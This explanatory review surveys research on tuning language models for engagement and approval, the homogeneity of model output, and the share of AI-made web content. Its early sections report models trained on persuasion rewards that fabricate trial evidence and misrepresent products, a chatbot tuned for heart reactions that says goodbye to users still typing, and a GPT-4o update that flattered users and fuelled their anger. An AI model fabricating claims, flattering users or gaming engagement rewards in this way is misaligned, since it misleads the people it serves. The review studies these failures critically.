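In a test with real people, 38 participants compared sales pitches that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated shoppers' taste in sales writing resembled that of real ones, but it doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches. Training raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation by only a third of a percentage point, far too little to explain a result six points above an even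 split, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its sales hardly improved. Sales and misrepresentation were therefore less closely linked than the title's bargain, success in exchange for honesty, implies.

### Inventing evidence at the Old Bailey

A later experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invention easier to spot. Another model played a juror and reported, after each of three speeches, how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for raising that probability.

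When facing a sceptical juror, the prosecutor made about one fabricated claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. In the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing a man in white clothes during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The fabrication carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of the models' training.

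Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from invented evidence. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each dishonest or coercive tactic, the smaller model used 57% fewer of them, but its persuasiveness improved by only 27%, compared with about three quarters without the penalty and under slightly different instructions. So a company could train a more honest persuader if it accepted a smaller gain in persuasiveness.

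This experiment also used small models and a simulated audience, and it cast the model as a prosecutor, whose job is to win. Still, it comes closer than *Moloch's Bargain* to showing that the reward itself caused the harm, because fabrication rose steeply during training and rose further when the juror was harder to convince.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as the overuse of cues that are legitimate in moderation. It proposes a system in which one model steers a headline towards engagement while another steers it away from clickbait. If this view is right, the damage should depend on how hard developers push for engagement.

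Meta tested this on real users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji. Only about one in a thousand did. They then made three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

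| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. At both weights, it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training for one kind of engagement could easily have reduced another here, since users who keep being told goodbye will presumably leave.

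This is the best evidence so far that tuning for a reaction can make a model worse, because the three versions were otherwise the same. At the lower weight, the loss was small and the team saw no repeated goodbyes. However, the helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' preferences, so it is an estimate of quality, not a count of mistakes. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, which suggests that training on hearts did little to reward accuracy.

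### The flattering GPT-4o

In the best-known failure of this kind, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

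The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

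Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

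OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode cannot show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does show that if users' approval is used both to help train a model and to decide whether to release it, an overly flattering model will pass the test. OpenAI caught this one within days because the flattery was blatant, but a slightly flattering model could pass the same test and stay in use for years.

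### Chatbots tuned to bring people back

Meta has since published *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of tuning chatbots for engagement over many versions. It covers the models behind the AI characters that users can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement in week-long randomised tests. The largest increases on the two measures reported were 8.8% for how regularly people engaged and 19.4% for how much they did when they engaged.

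The team decided against using thumbs-up ratings directly as a reward. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the team recognised this as the problem OpenAI had run into. It relied mainly on trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies, and used predicted user reactions only to help select training examples. Even so, one version's replies were full of emojis, and real users engaged with it 2.9% less deeply than with its predecessor, although the reward model for user conversations scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. The team then aimed to keep that percentage below 65%.

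Several measures of quality improved while engagement rose. Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the models lectured people less. In tests where people mildly provoked the characters, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions. But the seventh version did worse than the general-purpose Llama model it came from, scoring 50.5% against 68.0% on a hard mathematics test and 66.6% against 86.0% on a coding test. Training a model for any kind of social chat might have lowered these scores as much, so it is unclear whether the engagement target caused the drop, and people chatting with fictional characters are unlikely to need either skill. A more important limitation is that the quality measures mostly cover refusals, tone, formatting and obedience to instructions. They would not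 show whether users came away believing something false or spent more time with the characters than they wished to.

Tuning a model for clicks can also improve results other than clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that writes search suggestions for the Chinese shopping site Taobao and was trained with click rates as a reward. In a thirty-day test, orders traced to the suggestions rose by 10.3%, and the share of users who came back within a week rose by 3.7%. Shoppers can click on a misleading suggestion without buying anything, so the rise in orders is some evidence that the suggestions were useful.

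## Why do language models produce such similar text?

The experiments on clicks and approval measured quality more than variety. Researchers who have measured variety in language models' output mostly find that chatbots give different people very similar answers. They disagree about how serious this is and which part of training causes it.

The formula for the training loss does not support the idea that lowering the loss pushes every model towards the average of its training data. Lowering the loss would have this effect if prediction itself made models' text similar, which is a common explanation. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) gives this explanation, arguing that predicting the next piece of text favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers.

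### What a low loss requires

Suppose half the lentil soup recipes in the training data call for cumin, 30% for curry powder and 20% for mint. The standard training loss, called cross-entropy, is

Loss = −Σ p(x) × ln q(x)

where p(x) is the share of option x in the data, q(x) is the probability the model gives it, and Σ means adding up over all the options. A model that gives the three spices their true shares has a loss of 1.03. If it leans towards cumin, with 66%, 24% and 10%, the loss is 1.10. At 98%, 1% and 1% it is 2.31, and a model that rules out mint altogether has an infinite loss. No other set of probabilities does as well as the true shares, so the loss rewards a model for matching the whole distribution of text, rare forms included.

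This is because the loss equals the entropy of the data (a measure of its variety), which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is zero only when the two match.

Sourati and his co-authors also argue that training text overrepresents dominant languages and cultures, and the formula doesn't contradict this. Even if a model's output matched the web perfectly, a village's lentil soup would appear in it only as often as it does on the web.

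### Rare recipes and cautious sampling

Real models match their data imperfectly, and they probably do worst on rare forms. Suppose one recipe in 10,000 uses dried limes and the model gives them half the probability it should. Correcting this error would lower the loss by only about 0.00002, and the model has few examples to learn from.

The range of output can narrow further when software picks words from the model's probabilities, because developers often set it to favour likely words. A setting called temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities, which gives the most likely words a larger share. Top-p sampling drops the least likely options. With a cut-off of 0.75, it would keep cumin and curry powder, which together make up 80%, and never choose mint.

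Earlier research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that a higher temperature was only weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence, which gives developers a reason to be careful about raising it. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that models' answers stayed alike even at high temperatures. It traces part of the problem to chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's words from the model's.

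### When raters prefer the familiar

Preference tuning usually maximises a reward minus a penalty for leaving the original model, as AdLlama's training did. Without AdLlama's extra term for length, the problem has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%. β is the strength of the penalty. If raters like all three soups equally, every probability grows by the same factor and the shares stay the same, so tuning for approval does not have to reduce variety.

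It does reduce variety if raters have a taste for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

reward = usefulness + α × ln(old probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Put into the solution, this gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness / β)

If the three soups are equally useful, the last factor cancels out and only the power is left. When α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the new shares.

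| | Cumin | Curry powder | Mint | Chance that two cooks get the same spice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| α = β (squared) | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 50% |
| α = 4β (fifth power) | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% | 85% |

A slight preference among raters for text that sounds normal is enough to make a model's outputs more alike, even if no rater dislikes the less common answers. Training magnifies this preference when the penalty for departing from the base model is weak.

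Zhang's team looked for the bias in real ratings, using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model (a model trained only to predict text) supplied the probabilities. These estimates can't go directly into the table, because the team measured predictability per word piece and the formula needs the probability of the whole answer. Some of the preference may also not be bias, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and predictable prose may be easier to follow.

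Reward models can add preferences that people don't have. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each answer, or each pair of answers, to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the human scores less closely when the answers were of similar quality or the judges disagreed. If β is 0.1 in the formula and a reward model wrongly adds 0.1 to cumin's reward, cumin's share rises from 50% to 73%.

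### Copying a few teachers

Typicality bias can't account for all of the narrowing, because much of it happens before preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4% out of a possible 100%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, lowered the score by 24.6 percentage points to 20.8%. Preference tuning lowered it by another 10 points to 10.8%.

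*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed three versions of another open model, Olmo 3, across 15 tasks. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think and learned from answers by a wider set of models. RL-Zero skipped imitation and preference tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning each stage removed or restored.

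| Version | After imitation | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different stages, which suggests that the data matters at least as much as the method. This may explain why studies disagree about the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which imitation preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. The loss is partly reversible, since training Instruct on more varied answers recovered some of the variety that Think had lost.

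A good part of the sameness seems to come from models copying other models rather than from optimising for approval. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the copied models had themselves been tuned and may have passed on the effects.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a coding test, where much of the base model's variety had come from mistakes. The trade-off between variety and quality was clearest in creative writing. Sixteen stories by the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, and sixteen by the tuned models about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. AI judges may also favour familiar writing, though. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a study in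 which one preferred typical AI style to the unpredictability of human writing.

The tuned models' wording became more varied as their stories became more alike. On the story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader can't see this similarity in a single story, only across many, as when a model keeps writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* traces that habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its tuning data.

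### The Artificial Hivemind

A language model that tends to add cumin to recipes affects the recipes of everyone who asks it for one, while a cook who does the same affects only her own. This would matter less if different companies' models had different tendencies.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. To score how similar two answers were, the team used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The team used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a low temperature did not cause the similarity.

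Responses from different models were almost as similar to each other, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both described a line of phone cases with phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Switching chatbots may therefore not give a user a new idea.

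Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated requests are too low a baseline, because any two sensible metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a blurb for an invented religion. They measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The models still repeat ideas, but the original comparison made the repetition look larger than it is.

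The original study also had no human answers to compare with. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so may just be matching its training data. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded the responses because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had written for a Reddit writing forum. Human judges and three automatic methods all found that the models' stories were more similar to one another than the human stories were. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic plot. It resembled individual human stories well enough, but the models' stories as a group lacked the variety found across many human authors. Raising the temperature and telling the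 models what to avoid did not increase variety much.

### Newer models

More capable models do not clearly produce more varied text. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the similarity test on 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using requests for metaphors on twelve topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% in a set of answers from the original study. This is weak evidence of improvement because the two sets came from different models and slightly different requests.

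*The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models. Across six major providers, newer models tended to give more conventional answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual the answers were. Among models of similar size, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's Claude models followed the trend at first and then departed from it. The study attributes the gap between a conventional model and one of the most unusual to training after the base model, which suggests that developers can influence how conventional a model's answers are.

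*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that models from 2026 had notably larger vocabularies than those from 2024, although vocabulary rankings largely reflect how much a model writes. It also found that human speakers still differed from one another more than models did. A larger vocabulary would not be enough to make text more varied, because Olmo's stories became more alike as their wording grew richer.

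### Asking for five answers

Much of the missing variety is still in the tuned model, and a different request can bring some of it out. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for several with probabilities should get a typical set, which is closer to the range in the training data. When asked directly to name an American state, models kept returning California and Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

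In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of a direct request. After preference tuning, Tulu 3 kept 23.8% of the base model's variety with a direct request and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. Verbalized sampling does much better than switching off reasoning, though about a third of the variety was still missing in the Tulu 3 test.

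Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, but its benefit may come from requesting several answers at once rather than from the probabilities. Human judges rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Directly requested jokes scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. For poems, the gap between the last two methods was wider, with the plain request scoring 2.07 and verbalized sampling 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling no better overall than asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

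Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied metaphors by rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the team did not test whether the metaphors were good. All these methods also depend on somebody using them, and a cook who wants one soup recipe for tonight has no reason to ask for five with probabilities. A chatbot's provider could, however, build such a request into the product.

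### Pictures and captions in a loop

Variety can shrink further when one model's output becomes another's input, even if neither is trained further. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. In each of 100 rounds, LLaVA described the current picture in at most 50 words and the generator drew a new one from that caption. The team did 700 runs, starting from 100 very different scenes and running each at seven temperatures.

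One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city lights at night. The team sorted the final scenes into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made the pictures change more from round to round but led to much the same kinds of scene. Tests with three other image generators and three other captioning models also ended in clusters of similar pictures.

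The number 12 is approximate. It came from a rule of thumb for choosing how many groups to use, and the same rule gave larger numbers for the runs at each single temperature. Some groups are also broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic lighting. A separate loop in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) settled even faster, with successive pictures very similar from about the second round. But that measures how soon a single run stops changing, and different runs can still settle on different pictures.

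A 50-word caption can't describe everything in a picture, so the generator fills the gaps with whatever usually goes with the words it gets. Once a caption leaves out the peace deal, later steps can't recover it. This happens without retraining or any measure of engagement.

The computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal goes much further in *‘Visual elevator music’* (2026), writing that cultural stagnation is "already happening" because modern culture increasingly passes through systems that summarise, regenerate and rank it. He concedes that captions lose detail whether a person or a machine writes them. Hintze and colleagues likewise cite classic experiments in which people retold stories or redrew pictures from memory, one after another, and the content drifted towards what they already expected. Drift towards the familiar is therefore not unique to AI.

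A closed loop also leaves out most of what keeps human culture varied, because nobody in it rejects a dull picture, remembers the original or adds something from their own experience. Hintze and colleagues cite research on drawing in which feedback between people helped preserve variety, while passing drawings down a chain simplified them. Their result therefore applies most directly to automated pipelines, such as a website where one model describes popular pictures, another redraws them, and nobody checks the output.

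## How much online content is AI-made, and does it win attention?

If language models write alike, the effect on readers depends on how much of that writing is published and who sees it. Estimates of the AI-made share of online text range from a tenth to a half, mainly because they measure different things.

Suppose the web has 1,000 human-written lentil soup recipes, and people add 100 more in a year, 50 of them written by AI. AI has written 50% of the new recipes but only 4.5% of all recipes. If nearly everyone still reads the ten old recipes that come first in search results, the AI-written ones may get 1% of the views. A journalist could report any of these numbers as the share of recipes that AI writes. The share of views matters most for claims about what people learn from reading, but it is also the hardest to measure.

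### A quarter of the crawlable web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate for existing pages. It analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

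The growth is uneven across languages and domains. The share of pages containing AI-made text was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages with no English, though the second figure is less certain because the detector caught only 36% of non-English AI text in tests. About 30% of .com pages contained AI-made text, compared with 6% of .gov and .edu pages.

The team also sorted sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. In the highest tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages had AI-made text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest. The bottom two tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021.

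PageRank also gives a rough measure of exposure, because it equals the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Over the whole period, the top tier had about 4% of the pages but 30% of this time. If each tier's share of time was the same in August 2026, a random clicker would have found AI-made text on between 16% and 21% of pages, compared with 24% for the web as a whole. Real readers mostly arrive from searches, apps and feeds instead. The study also leaves out short texts and anything behind a login, which excludes most social media.

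### How detectors err

All these figures depend on detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. Some, such as Pangram, learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Another, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to language models and treats high predictability as a sign of AI writing. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to look for websites made up mostly of AI text, and wrongly flagged sites including an online Bible. The Bible appears so often in training data that language models can easily predict its wording.

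A false positive is a human text that the detector flags, and a false negative is an AI text that it misses. False positives matter most when AI text is rare. Suppose AI made 50 of 1,000 websites, and a detector catches all 50 but also flags 1% of the human ones. It flags 9 or 10 human sites, so about one flag in six is wrong, as He and Govindan calculate.

The problem can be much worse on real pages. Visokay and colleagues ran an open version of Pangram on English pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, and it flagged 4.5% of them. It caught 72% of the AI text in a test set. At those rates, it would flag 36 of the 50 AI sites and about 43 of the human ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

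Researchers can still correct the total. If p is the true share of AI text, s is the share of AI texts that the detector catches and f is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and therefore

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the detector flags 7.9% of sites, and the formula gives (7.9 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or 5%, which is the true share. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with two detectors and separate false-positive rates for different types of page.

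The correction works only if the error rates are right for today's web, and nobody has a labelled sample of today's web to check them on. The team allowed the rates to change once, after 2021, and fifteen versions of their model then gave an August 2026 share between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no change, the figure was 27.7%, though that model fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift from month to month, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, because a rise in flags could then reflect a worsening detector instead of more AI text. The true uncertainty is therefore much wider than the team's official range of 22.9% to 24.4%.

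Some evidence of growth comes from writing style rather than AI detectors. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, counted stylistic habits typical of chatbots on web pages from after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as common, and so did words such as "delve" and "tapestry". Almost all of the rise in these words came by early 2024, while em dashes became common later, so no single habit is a reliable gauge.

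### Why the estimates differ

Bestvater and colleagues ran a detector on 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI writing on 10%. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives a much higher figure, reporting that 50% of new articles are mostly AI-generated.

| Items counted | Date | AI-made share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% | Graphite |
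| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| All English pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |

The 10% figure is lower than the 35% figure because it includes pages that are older than AI. The 35% is also less representative. According to Pew Research Center's notes on method, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset. Graphite's sample is narrower still. It includes only articles and lists of at least 100 words, which leaves out pages such as product listings and forums. A language model probably saves publishers the most work on articles.

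Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages. Both teams counted existing pages from Common Crawl and relied mainly on the same detector. Part of the difference arises because Visokay's team dropped pages with little text, and AI-made text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. They also added an allowance for AI text that the detector misses. They estimate that the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages, which is closer to Pew's figure but still higher. Pew seems to have used a stricter cut-off, since it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and this may explain some of the remaining gap.

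The studies also seem to disagree about growth. In Graphite's data, the AI-made share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while in Visokay's data, the AI-made share of all pages has risen faster than before. A constant share of new pages raises the overall share, but by less each year if the number of new pages stays the same. In the recipe example, the AI-made share would go from 4.5% to 8.3% to 11.5%. Faster growth therefore needs another explanation, such as a rise in the number of new pages, the spread of AI from articles to other kinds of page, or a change in the detector's errors.

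These estimates are all far below an older forecast. In a 2022 report, Europol expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

### What people come across

Search results are the closest we have to a measure of what people see on the web. In 2025, He and Govindan's team searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions taken from wikiHow titles. Of the sites in the top 20 results that they could classify, 13.6% consisted mostly of AI text, and about two-thirds of the questions brought up at least one such site. The team judged each site on 15 pages instead of one, which cut the false-positive rate to 0.12%. Among sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, the share was 20.9%. This suggests that search filters out some AI-made sites, although part of the gap must reflect growth between the two dates.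 Both figures are probably too low, because the detector misses text from the newest models.

These sites were also more likely than others to sell goods and services and less likely to offer subscriptions or other reasons to return, and they seem to depend on one-off visits. That weakens the objection that publishers of bad content will lose their customers, because disappointing readers does little harm to a site that doesn't rely on repeat visits.

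Graphite reports that AI-generated articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. It suspects that they get less traffic than human-written ones, but it did not measure traffic. Graphite is a marketing agency that works on search rankings, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Other AI search tools do use such pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the AI detector Pangram classified 27.8% of the sources cited by Microsoft's Copilot as AI-generated. Most of the websites with AI-generated sources in that study had only one such source. A chatbot can therefore pass on the contents of obscure pages that its users would not otherwise have opened.

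The evidence is patchier elsewhere. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined long comments in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and counted only those that a detector flagged as AI-written with at least 99% confidence. The share peaked at 8.5% among teenagers in February 2023, but never passed 1.3% in discussion communities, such as the politics one. The count is cautious and the data are now old. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers.

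Counts of AI-made video are weaker evidence. The video-editing company Kapwing has published some for TikTok and YouTube, but each user gets a different feed, so a count from a few accounts or a list of channels can't show how much of what people generally watch is AI-made. Kapwing also sells tools for making videos, so it has something to gain from publicity.

The firms that sell detectors have a similar interest. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated With Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 estimate by Pangram's maker that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. The paper's own data show how much such a figure depends on what counts as AI-made. The detector sorts texts into four classes, from human-written to AI-generated. It classed 23% of LinkedIn posts from 2025 and 2026 as AI-generated and only 15% as human-written, so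 anything from 23% to 85% could count as involving AI. But it classed only 42% of posts from before ChatGPT as human-written. The paper also cites a study of self-published books by Chakrabarty and colleagues, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, whose title states its conclusion.

### Engagement on LinkedIn

To test whether AI-written posts win more engagement, Wu's team collected 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, from June 2025 to February 2026, and gave each an AI score from 0 to 1. For the 106,968 authors with two or more posts, they then compared each author's posts with one another, which removes the effect of some people being more popular than others.

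When a post scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts, it received 1.5% more reactions and comments. That is about one extra reaction or comment on a typical post, which gets 76. If the same rate held across the whole scale, from 0 to 1, the difference would be about 16%.

Most of this was associated with ordinary features of the posts. Higher-scoring posts were longer, and a post twice as long as the author's others got 24% more engagement. They were also less likely to contain a link, and posts with links got 17% less engagement. They more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. One, for example, told readers to comment "TRUST" to receive something. Posts that asked for comments got about 60% more of them, but only 3% of posts did so.

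Together, the ten features the team examined accounted for 92.4% of the association. Length contributed 59.9 percentage points, links 34.0 and requests for engagement 4.8, while formatting and tone slightly offset these. A human author could write a longer post and leave out the link without AI. On this evidence, LinkedIn rewards things that AI makes easier or that people who use AI tend to do, rather than AI writing itself. Leaving out links is also a small loss for readers, because although some would have led to advertising, others would have let them check a claim.

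Wu and colleagues say their data can't show that AI caused the extra engagement. People may use AI for the posts they care about most, such as those launching a new business, and these might have done well anyway. The analysis of features has the same weakness, since AI may make posts longer, but people with a lot to say may also be more likely to use AI. The team counted reactions and comments, so they also can't tell whether readers liked these posts more or LinkedIn's ranking showed them to more people.

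The AI score is also a problem, because posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.39, against 0.50 for recent ones. Pew used the same detector on web pages and treated any score above 0.2 as a sign of AI. Either LinkedIn prose has always resembled AI writing or the two teams ran the detector differently. In both cases, a high score may partly reflect a polished, businesslike style. If readers engage more with that style, high scores would go with more engagement even if nobody had used AI. Running the same comparison on the older posts would show how much of the association comes from style alone.

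The team also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose average score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of the period than in the first, and those whose score fell by as much got 6.4% less. This fits the idea that AI helps, but the first group also posted 10.7% more often, so they may have started to take LinkedIn more seriously.

Comparisons between authors are less favourable to AI. After adjusting for follower count, authors with higher average scores received fewer reactions but considerably more comments. On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues found that AI-generated text got about as much engagement as human text, and more in a few cases. So there is little sign that users avoid AI writing when they aren't told it is AI-written, and no good evidence yet that it attracts much extra attention.

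### The penalty for a label

Wu and colleagues cite several experiments in which people responded less favourably to content when told that AI was involved. On TikTok, labels disclosing AI-generated content reduced engagement. Readers rated news headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. People also preferred the same artwork when they believed a human had made it.

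These results are compatible with the LinkedIn study because experiments with labels keep the content the same and change only what people believe about its origin. Most LinkedIn authors don't say whether they used AI, and research that Wu's team cites shows that readers are bad at spotting it. In a Gartner survey from June 2026, which the team also cites, 49% of American consumers said that generative AI had made the quality of content worse. These people may well dislike AI writing and still react to a post without knowing that AI wrote it. Here too, engagement differs from stated preference, but the cause may be missing information rather than a lack of self-control.

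Authors have an incentive to use AI and not disclose it. Disclosure reduces the engagement they get, which is a problem for any platform that relies on authors to label their own work.

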